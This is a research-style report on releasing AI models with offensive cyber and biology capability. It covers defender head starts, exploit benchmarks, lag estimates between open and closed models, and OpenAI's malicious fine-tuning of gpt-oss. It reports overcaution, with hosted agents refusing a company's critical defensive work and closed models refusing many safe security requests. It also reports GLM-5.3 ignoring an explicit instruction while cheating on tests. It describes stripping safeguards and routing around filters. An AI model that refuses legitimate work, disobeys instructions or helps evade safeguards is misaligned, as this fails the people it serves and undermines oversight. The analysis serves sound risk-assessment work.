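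Adoption matters even more. If the laboratory releases the model immediately and attackers use it but small projects don't, the first-column figure rises from 800 million to 2,560 million, nearly twice the figure for no release. The example also leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw from its published fix. Including them would count most against the policies that lead defenders to publish the most fixes.

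### The case for a head start

Defenders need more time than attackers to benefit from the same model, which is a good argument for giving it to them first. Landolt and colleagues studied this as a game in which a laboratory decides how long defenders have a new model to themselves, and a defender and an attacker then race to fix or exploit a few flaws.

In a game where the attacker and defender received each new model at the same time, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The defender's expected loss hardly changed, falling from 13.79 to 13.22 on the game's scale. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one model behind, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the expected loss to 9.47. Withholding the new model from both sides would not give defenders this lead, so these results support early access for defenders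 more than secrecy.

The best head start in their main case was 24 weeks, but that figure is not reliable enough to be a recommendation. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results and other published evidence. The researchers also chose the cost of delay, which strongly affects the result. Giving defenders a head start does have some practical support. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release.

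A head start is useful only if defenders finish before attackers obtain an equal model elsewhere. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years:

P(success) = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start has about a 70% chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, its chance of success is 11%, and even an unlimited head start could not raise that above one in nine. A laboratory would need to estimate both rates before claiming that a given delay protects anyone.

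### The case for broad access

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. Commey points out that a state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model, while defenders with few resources often can't. With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it would therefore add more to defenders' capabilities than to attackers'.

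Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends entirely on how quickly each group finds substitutes for the model. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release, though default safeguards might still deter some of them.

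Defenders also need a model that will help them. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, leading hosted agents refused some of the company's critical defensive work. The company therefore switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. In the researchers' own tests, five of seven closed models refused every request that security experts had classed as risky, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

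The three open-weight models in those tests rarely refused a request. On tasks where the researchers could check the answers, the models succeeded on 62–68% of safe requests and 59–64% of risky ones, so they were about as useful for risky work as for safe work.

A host could partly address this complaint by refusing less often for users whose identity it knows. Open weights would still have an advantage for organisations that cannot send sensitive data to another company, a benefit NTIA also noted.

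Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges used for the assumptions. The share for controlled access rose from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones.

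Controlled access does badly in many of these comparisons because it reaches so few defenders, though a developer can partly fix this by admitting more of them. In the worked example, vetted access leaves 740 million exposed machine-days when attackers have no equal model. If the laboratory also vetted the small projects, and they all used the model, the total would fall to about 160 million. But a programme with thousands of small members also has thousands of accounts that attackers could steal.

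## Benchmarks and simulated networks

In the worked example, the best policy depended on whether attackers already had an equally capable model. A developer can check this only by comparing its model with public ones on the same tasks. Most published comparisons use three benchmarks built from real software flaws that maintainers have since fixed. Government testers also have models attempt whole intrusions in simulated networks.

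### What each benchmark measures

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can confirm a flaw, using 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a written description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but doesn't give an attacker control of anything. When the benchmark came out, the best systems succeeded on about 20% of the tasks.

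*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards control of the program. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, with the sandbox and other protections left on. The model sees a description of the flaw and its fix, and has 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one command. Sixteen automatic checks record its progress: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the fault, four for controlling memory inside the sandbox, five for reading, writing or locating memory outside it, and two for taking over the program. A run that passes the final check, arbitrary code execution, has produced a complete exploit, which lets the attacker run any code they like.

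*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each flaw, the model starts with an input that triggers it and normally has two hours to build an exploit that retrieves a secret string. The model can reach the string only by running code without authorisation, and it gets no credit for partial progress. A second AI agent then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

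ExploitGym's main results come from tests with several standard protections switched off, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with the protections on, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

The judging rule also lowers the scores, because it counts only successes that used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret string 210 times, but 90 of those retrievals did not use that flaw. The lower figure of 120 is useful to a defender who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is. For a laboratory worried about misuse, 210 is arguably the better number, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

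### GLM-5.3 and its predecessor

Z.ai published results on all three benchmarks in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The closed models in its comparison are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives results for the two GLM models and the two stronger closed models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 (with fallback) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
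| CyberGym, tasks solved | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average coverage | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

*Z.ai's figures. The GLM models attempted 869 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks.*

"With fallback" probably means that another model answered when Fable 5's filters blocked a request, so that column may understate what Fable 5 can do without filters. Z.ai also does not list the closed models among those it ran on ExploitGym. *GLM-5.3*, a commentary by the Italian technology company noze, points out that their scores must come from elsewhere.

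Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 state of the art on CyberGym, but its lead over Fable 5 is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks. Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. On ExploitGym, Fable 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3. CyberGym no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, and a laboratory that relied on it could conclude that an open model had caught up when it was still well behind at building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the same problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which used several tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

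Z.ai accepts that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

The difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which comes entirely from post-training, matters more for release decisions than the comparison with closed models. In six hours, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Greater willingness to help probably explains little of this improvement. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the older model never refused when tested on ten ExploitBench tasks.

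The released GLM-5.2's score in June therefore badly understated what the same base could do by August with further training. Outsiders might not have managed the same improvement, and the model card does not give the cost of the extra training.

Z.ai has a commercial interest in high scores, but its ExploitBench figures closely match those from outside tests of the same models. Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) put them at 24% and 32%. CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2 gave 21.4%, so differences in set-up can change a score by about three points.

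### Partial credit and complete exploits

GLM-5.3's average coverage of 54.4% is the share of checks it passed, not the share of flaws for which it built working exploits. Z.ai ran the model three times on each flaw, counted every check that it passed in at least one run, and averaged the results. A model that reached and triggered every flaw but never gained control of anything would pass five of the sixteen checks, for a score of about 31%. Kimi K3 scored almost the same, 32%, and the UK AISI / CAISI testers found that it achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

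Anthropic counted complete exploits instead. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3 passes more than half of the checks but completes an exploit in about one attempt in eight.

Both measures are valid. Average coverage shows progress before any complete exploit appears, so it is useful as an early warning. It is also somewhat relevant to misuse, because a skilled attacker could finish a partial exploit by hand. The count of complete exploits is much more relevant for attackers who need the model to do everything. Other measures fall between the two. For example, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports the share of runs that at least get outside the sandbox.

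### What 50 and 56 out of 410 can show

The success rates are 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

SE = √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The 95% interval then runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. This is consistent with equal success rates, but also with Mythos Preview succeeding about 50% more often than GLM-5.3.

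However, the 410 attempts were not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so there were presumably ten attempts at each. The repeats help show which model does better on those flaws, but they are much less useful for predicting how either model would do on other flaws in V8, because ten attempts at one flaw mostly measure how hard that flaw is.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each flaw and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The standard error grows from 2.3 to about 5.5 points, and the interval extends about 11 points either side of the observed difference. That interval is too wide if the same flaws are difficult for both models, because the variation they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Measuring how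 much cancels would require the results for each flaw.

Those results would also show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. Fifty successes could come from exploiting five flaws in every run, or from succeeding once or twice on most of the 41. An attacker who can make ten attempts at each flaw and check the results automatically would exploit far more flaws in the second case.

The absolute rates are not a reliable guide to other tests, because the same model can do much better or worse under different conditions. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview, given three runs at each of the 41 flaws, completed exploits for 18. The median for those 18 was two successful runs out of three, so the overall success rate was at least 23%. In Anthropic's later count, it was 13.7%. The set-up must have differed somehow, and the difference may not have affected both models equally.

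Anthropic also ran an internal test of 100 randomly chosen exploit tasks, but the result rests on very little data. GLM-5.3 took control of the program in four tasks, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. The much larger gap on ExploitGym is better evidence that GLM-5.3 is stronger.

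The evidence shows at most that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are in the same range on V8 flaws. Mythos Preview looks stronger on ExploitGym, where it solved 157 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105, although different teams ran those tests with slightly different task sets and timing. Anthropic sells closed models and wants governments to test capable open ones, so it has some interest in GLM-5.3 looking dangerous. Z.ai also has an interest in GLM-5.3 scoring high, though for the opposite reason.

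### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached a similar level. AISI published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested models on 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI classed 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

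AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The table combines AISI's results with CAISI's estimates, which pool scores from several cyber benchmarks.

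| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
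| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, pooled benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, pooled benchmarks | US frontier (model not named) | About 4 months |

AISI puts the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a non-frontier model from seven months earlier. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. Evidence at the expert level is also limited, with only eight tasks.

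CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why it helps to pool several tests. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. GLM-5.2 was well behind on both, with 39.3% and 21.4%. A developer could make the gap between its model and a rival's look much larger or smaller by reporting only one of these tests.

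The lag estimates show when closed models reached the level that an open model has now, but they don't predict when open models will match today's best closed models. AISI warned that its result gave little indication of whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Kumari reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier, which included models available only to vetted users. Writing for Anthropic in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available in six to twelve months. If Anthropic's later count is a fair comparison, GLM-5.3 reached that level on ExploitBench in about three months.

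If the four-month lag continues, defenders with early access to a closed model can expect a similar open model to end their head start within months, whatever any single laboratory decides. But two estimates of about four months are too few to establish a dependable rule, and the lag may be longer for whole intrusions.

A model's results on exploits do not fully predict its results on whole intrusions. Kimi K3 built no complete V8 exploit on ExploitBench, yet it finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that the model can complete the attack.

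GLM-5.3 has also completed whole simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tested the model on 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, built alternative routes when needed and repaired its own scripts.

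### Software, time and effort

A model's score partly reflects the program that runs it. This program passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls what stays in the model's context. In Lee and Brumley's standard program, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox, or got further, on 13 flaws at an average of $51 a run. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it did so on 20 flaws at $10 a run, and completed one exploit that it had not completed before.

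Small changes to the instructions can help one model and hurt another. Lee and Brumley tried adding reminders to keep going, submit partial work and finish in time. GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22 on the same measure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. Using identical software for every model is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show each model's best performance, and an attacker would choose whatever suited the model they had.

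Time limits also affect the ranking, because a short limit hides more of the stronger model's capability. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, having solved around 15 tasks, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Z.ai's two-hour and six-hour limits on ExploitGym use adjusted time rather than clock time. Z.ai adjusted the time each model spent generating text by that model's usual speed, which it took as 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Noze interprets this as giving the models equal token budgets, but the footnote seems to describe something else. If Z.ai divided each model's token count by its usual speed, two hours would allow GLM-5.3 up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000.

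On that reading, Kimi K3's six-hour budget of 864,000 tokens is the closest match for GLM-5.3's two-hour budget. At these budgets, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70. The gap is much wider in the published two-hour scores, 105 and 36. Speed matters to an attacker who must act before a vulnerability is fixed, but for one with weeks to spare, the comparison at equal tokens is more informative.

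Price affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

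A model may also fail because testers haven't drawn out its full ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor solved 15. The researchers found that it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped, after an average of 14 minutes per task. If a model's weights are open, an attacker could train it out of that habit. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The testers did not retrain GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for offensive work, so these scores are lower bounds on the capability those models could reach.

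### Familiar code and missing defenders

Public benchmarks can overstate how good a model is at finding new flaws, because the model may have seen the code or the answers during training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. It reviewed a set of successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion it had already reached. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code despite an explicit instruction not to.

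A model that has memorised the original code can spot a planted flaw more easily by looking for what has changed. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw usually has no clean version to compare with. The 80% figure is therefore more of a reason to doubt scores for finding planted flaws than scores for building exploits, where the flaw is already known.

ExploitBench partly guards against copied answers by changing the memory layout between checks, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses from a published example will fail. Lee and Brumley saw models recalling general techniques rather than whole exploits, much as human researchers do, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. They designed the benchmark so that developers could use it for training, and held none of its 41 flaws back for testing. If a model were trained on those flaws, a high score would be little evidence that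 it could exploit others. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on financial programs called smart contracts by using only exploits reported after the models' training data ended.

The simulated networks leave out much of what stops real intrusions. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. Its designers also built in a route to the goal and gave the model initial access. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one full success that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has initial access. That is a much narrower ability than breaking into a well-run bank, but many real organisations have small, weakly defended networks.

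A complete exploit on ExploitBench still falls short of a usable attack. It gives control of the V8 process, which in a browser is roughly one tab. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploit would work on a slightly different version, evade security software or survive a restart. An attacker would also have to solve those problems, though a skilled one might need the model only for the part that ExploitBench measures.

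## Training a worst-case variant before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it as an attacker would to find out how far its scores could rise. In this process, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), the developer trains the most dangerous version it can, tests that version and keeps it private. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes the experiment.

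Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated misuse by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would not use the model as released.

### What OpenAI asked and how it tested

According to its model card for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It did not ask whether the release would do the same for cybersecurity. OpenAI also skipped worst-case training for AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it thought the model was far from High in that area and would not get there with a little more training.

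The researchers first used a further round of reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its scores on general science questions. They then trained it for each field separately, using the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. The training material included public question sets, private ones that OpenAI built with outside experts, and laboratory protocols into which another model, OpenAI o3, had inserted mistakes for the trained model to find. The researchers added the protocols because early experiments showed that models were furthest behind human experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

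For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a computer terminal with standard security tools. These challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. OpenAI kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could also browse the web, so the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions, and they saw no cheating.

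OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that it had judged below High in both fields. In biology it also compared them with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not retrain these three models, and they had no web access on its internal tests.

### What the training added in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that experts seldom write down. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model must work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with unpublished procedures supplied by scientists.

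| Model | Practical know-how | Long threat questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing and biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best other open model | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
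| OpenAI o3, no refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63–80 | About 20 | 42–54 | 36.4 |

*Percentages. Where the expert row gives a range, OpenAI used more than one way of setting the expert score.*

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* presents the model scores as charts, so the numbers here come from a third-party summary on the website Papernotes and may contain small errors. One of them conflicts with the paper's text, which puts the retrained gpt-oss a point ahead of o3 on practical know-how. The model card puts o3 ahead, and Zhang gives o3 the same 1.2-point lead as the table.

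Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model scored zero on the long threat questions because it refused to answer them, and 62.5% once it stopped refusing. Browsing added about eight points on practical know-how. The biology training then added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score of 28% has a standard error of about four points. The difference on that test between the original model and the fully trained one could easily be chance.

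SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On the three for which the summary gives an o3 score, the fully trained gpt-oss averaged 50.1%, o3 50.4%, and Perplexity Deep Research, which OpenAI used as a stand-in for DeepSeek R1 with a browser, 46.0%. On the fourth test, about virology, the version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2% and the fully trained one scored 36.4%. The test has 101 questions, so that drop may also be due to chance. An attacker can keep every version and use whichever works best for a given task, so a worst-case estimate should use the highest score from any variant, not just the score of the most trained one.

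Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise its scores. OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pretraining, so the researchers checked whether this had weakened the model. They removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model trained without this cut, and found that it did about as well as gpt-oss in biology. The cut therefore seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss, although Casper and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering worked much better and suggest that the details of the filter matter.

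### What the training added in cybersecurity

The security training did very little. On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which the model had to plan and carry out an operation from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the models received hints, but the model card says none did.

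Zero successes do not rule out a substantial success rate, because OpenAI made only 30 attempts for each evaluation. If that means 30 per network, the true success rate on any one network could still be almost 10% per attempt, and an attacker who made twelve attempts at that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The results make a rate that high on all five networks very unlikely, but they are compatible with a low rate on one or two of them.

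Training the model to stop refusing and to use a browser had helped in biology, but neither helped on the security tests. The original gpt-oss already never refused these tests. Even after the browser training, the model did not try to browse on 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful on only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, giving up on promising approaches and guessing at answers, and had little to do with security knowledge. Training on security puzzles did not fix these problems, which did not surprise Wallace and colleagues because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks.

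They also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions from another OpenAI model and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. Nothing they tried added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

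Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how much repeated attempts resemble each other. The attempts are independent if α is 1. At lower values, the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so extra attempts help less. With a made-up p of 5%, the model would reach 75% after 27 independent attempts. If α were about 0.56, it would need around 367, the number that OpenAI's fitted curve gave for gpt-oss.

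That number is a rough extrapolation, because the model card describes only 16 attempts per challenge. Wallace and colleagues thought hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Why OpenAI thought release was acceptable

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make was generally no more capable than o3, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, agreed. OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would advance the capabilities of open models, and found that on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

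The cybersecurity half of this is fairly convincing for August 2025, because the retrained model failed every simulated network, including the easy ones, and a model must remove bottlenecks to real operations to be rated High.

The biology result had a narrower margin. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the threshold lay between two systems that the company had released within months of each other. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on one test of 108 questions. The retrained gpt-oss scored 28% on it, against 42% for the median expert, so the conclusion probably holds even allowing for noise.

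The claim about existing open models is more debatable. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models, both before and after the extra training, and it also had the highest score of any open model on ProtocolQA. Every model still scored below the experts on both tests. Release may therefore have improved open models by a few points where they were weakest, and Wallace and colleagues accept that it may have added a small amount of new capability.

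The conclusion also depended on timing. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when it ran its tests, and found that gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss would not advance the field much. The same model would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. This is a small example of the ratchet problem, which is why Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

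OpenAI's researchers also warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High level, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model for certain tasks. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so almost anybody with a decent laptop could run an open model of that size at the High level. OpenAI ran its worst-case training only on the larger model.

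The paper's conclusion changed slightly in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the original abstract, the authors say the results contributed to the decision to release. In the later one, they say the results led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited, which is closer to what an experiment of this kind can support.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini after the same kind of training, and had an hour to question the researchers. The early results were for o4-mini, so OpenAI could still change the gpt-oss experiment in response to the reviewers' comments.

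METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17, including five of the six urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and reran every model. It added the exercise in which models look for planted mistakes in laboratory protocols because METR had asked for training data closer to what ProtocolQA tests. OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

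OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had internally registered thresholds for biology before testing, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how the registration worked. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release.

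Counting all three reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It turned down three that the reviewers had marked as urgent:

- Giving the model a better supporting program, which generates several attempts and picks the best, in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from it.
- Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
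- Estimating what an attacker could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open one wherever the closed one refuses. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused its test questions anyway, so the result would reveal little.

OpenAI's last answer is correct about the test questions, but closed models rarely refuse them because most are harmless stand-ins for real tasks. A closed model would refuse many of the real tasks, and an attacker would turn to gpt-oss for those. The reviewers had identified a plausible way to misuse the model that OpenAI's tests could not measure.

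OpenAI did not ask METR to review whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or whether the thresholds for High were in the right place. METR also did not consider what would happen if a better-funded organisation retrained the model and published the result. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights for others to build on.

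METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its report. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared how the published paper and the earlier draft dealt with thresholds, which were also the subject of METR's main remaining complaint.

### How far the results carry

OpenAI probably made a stronger attempt than most attackers could have in the summer of 2025, because it had a leading reinforcement learning system, staff who knew the model well and private data made with experts. But anyone who downloaded gpt-oss has since had more than a year to improve on the result. The scores are still only lower bounds on the capability someone could reach, though in biology they are tighter than the bounds a test of the original model would have given.

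Extra training may add more to other models' offensive skill than it added to gpt-oss in the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did not expect a dramatic improvement, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The model's main weakness was carrying out long tasks, and training on 264 security puzzles could do little to fix that. A model that handles long tasks well may gain far more from the same puzzles. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 raised its scores far more, although it may also have cost far more, so one developer cannot rely on another's estimate of how much training adds.

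It is also hard to tell whether gpt-oss was near its limit or OpenAI's method was poor. As a positive control, the developer could apply the same training to a model that others have already turned into a strong security variant. If that model's score rose, a flat result for gpt-oss would be much more reassuring.

The tests are only proxies. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is not the same as carrying it out, and capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles with known solutions. A repeat today could measure progress towards a working exploit against real software by using ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which did not exist when the original tests were run.

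OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, so its comparison probably overstated the added risk in biology. OpenAI made no comparison with open models in cybersecurity.

### Whether other developers have repeated it

No other developer appears to have published a comparable test of its own general-purpose model by late 2026. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for open weights, because one expert can publish a retrained version for everyone else.

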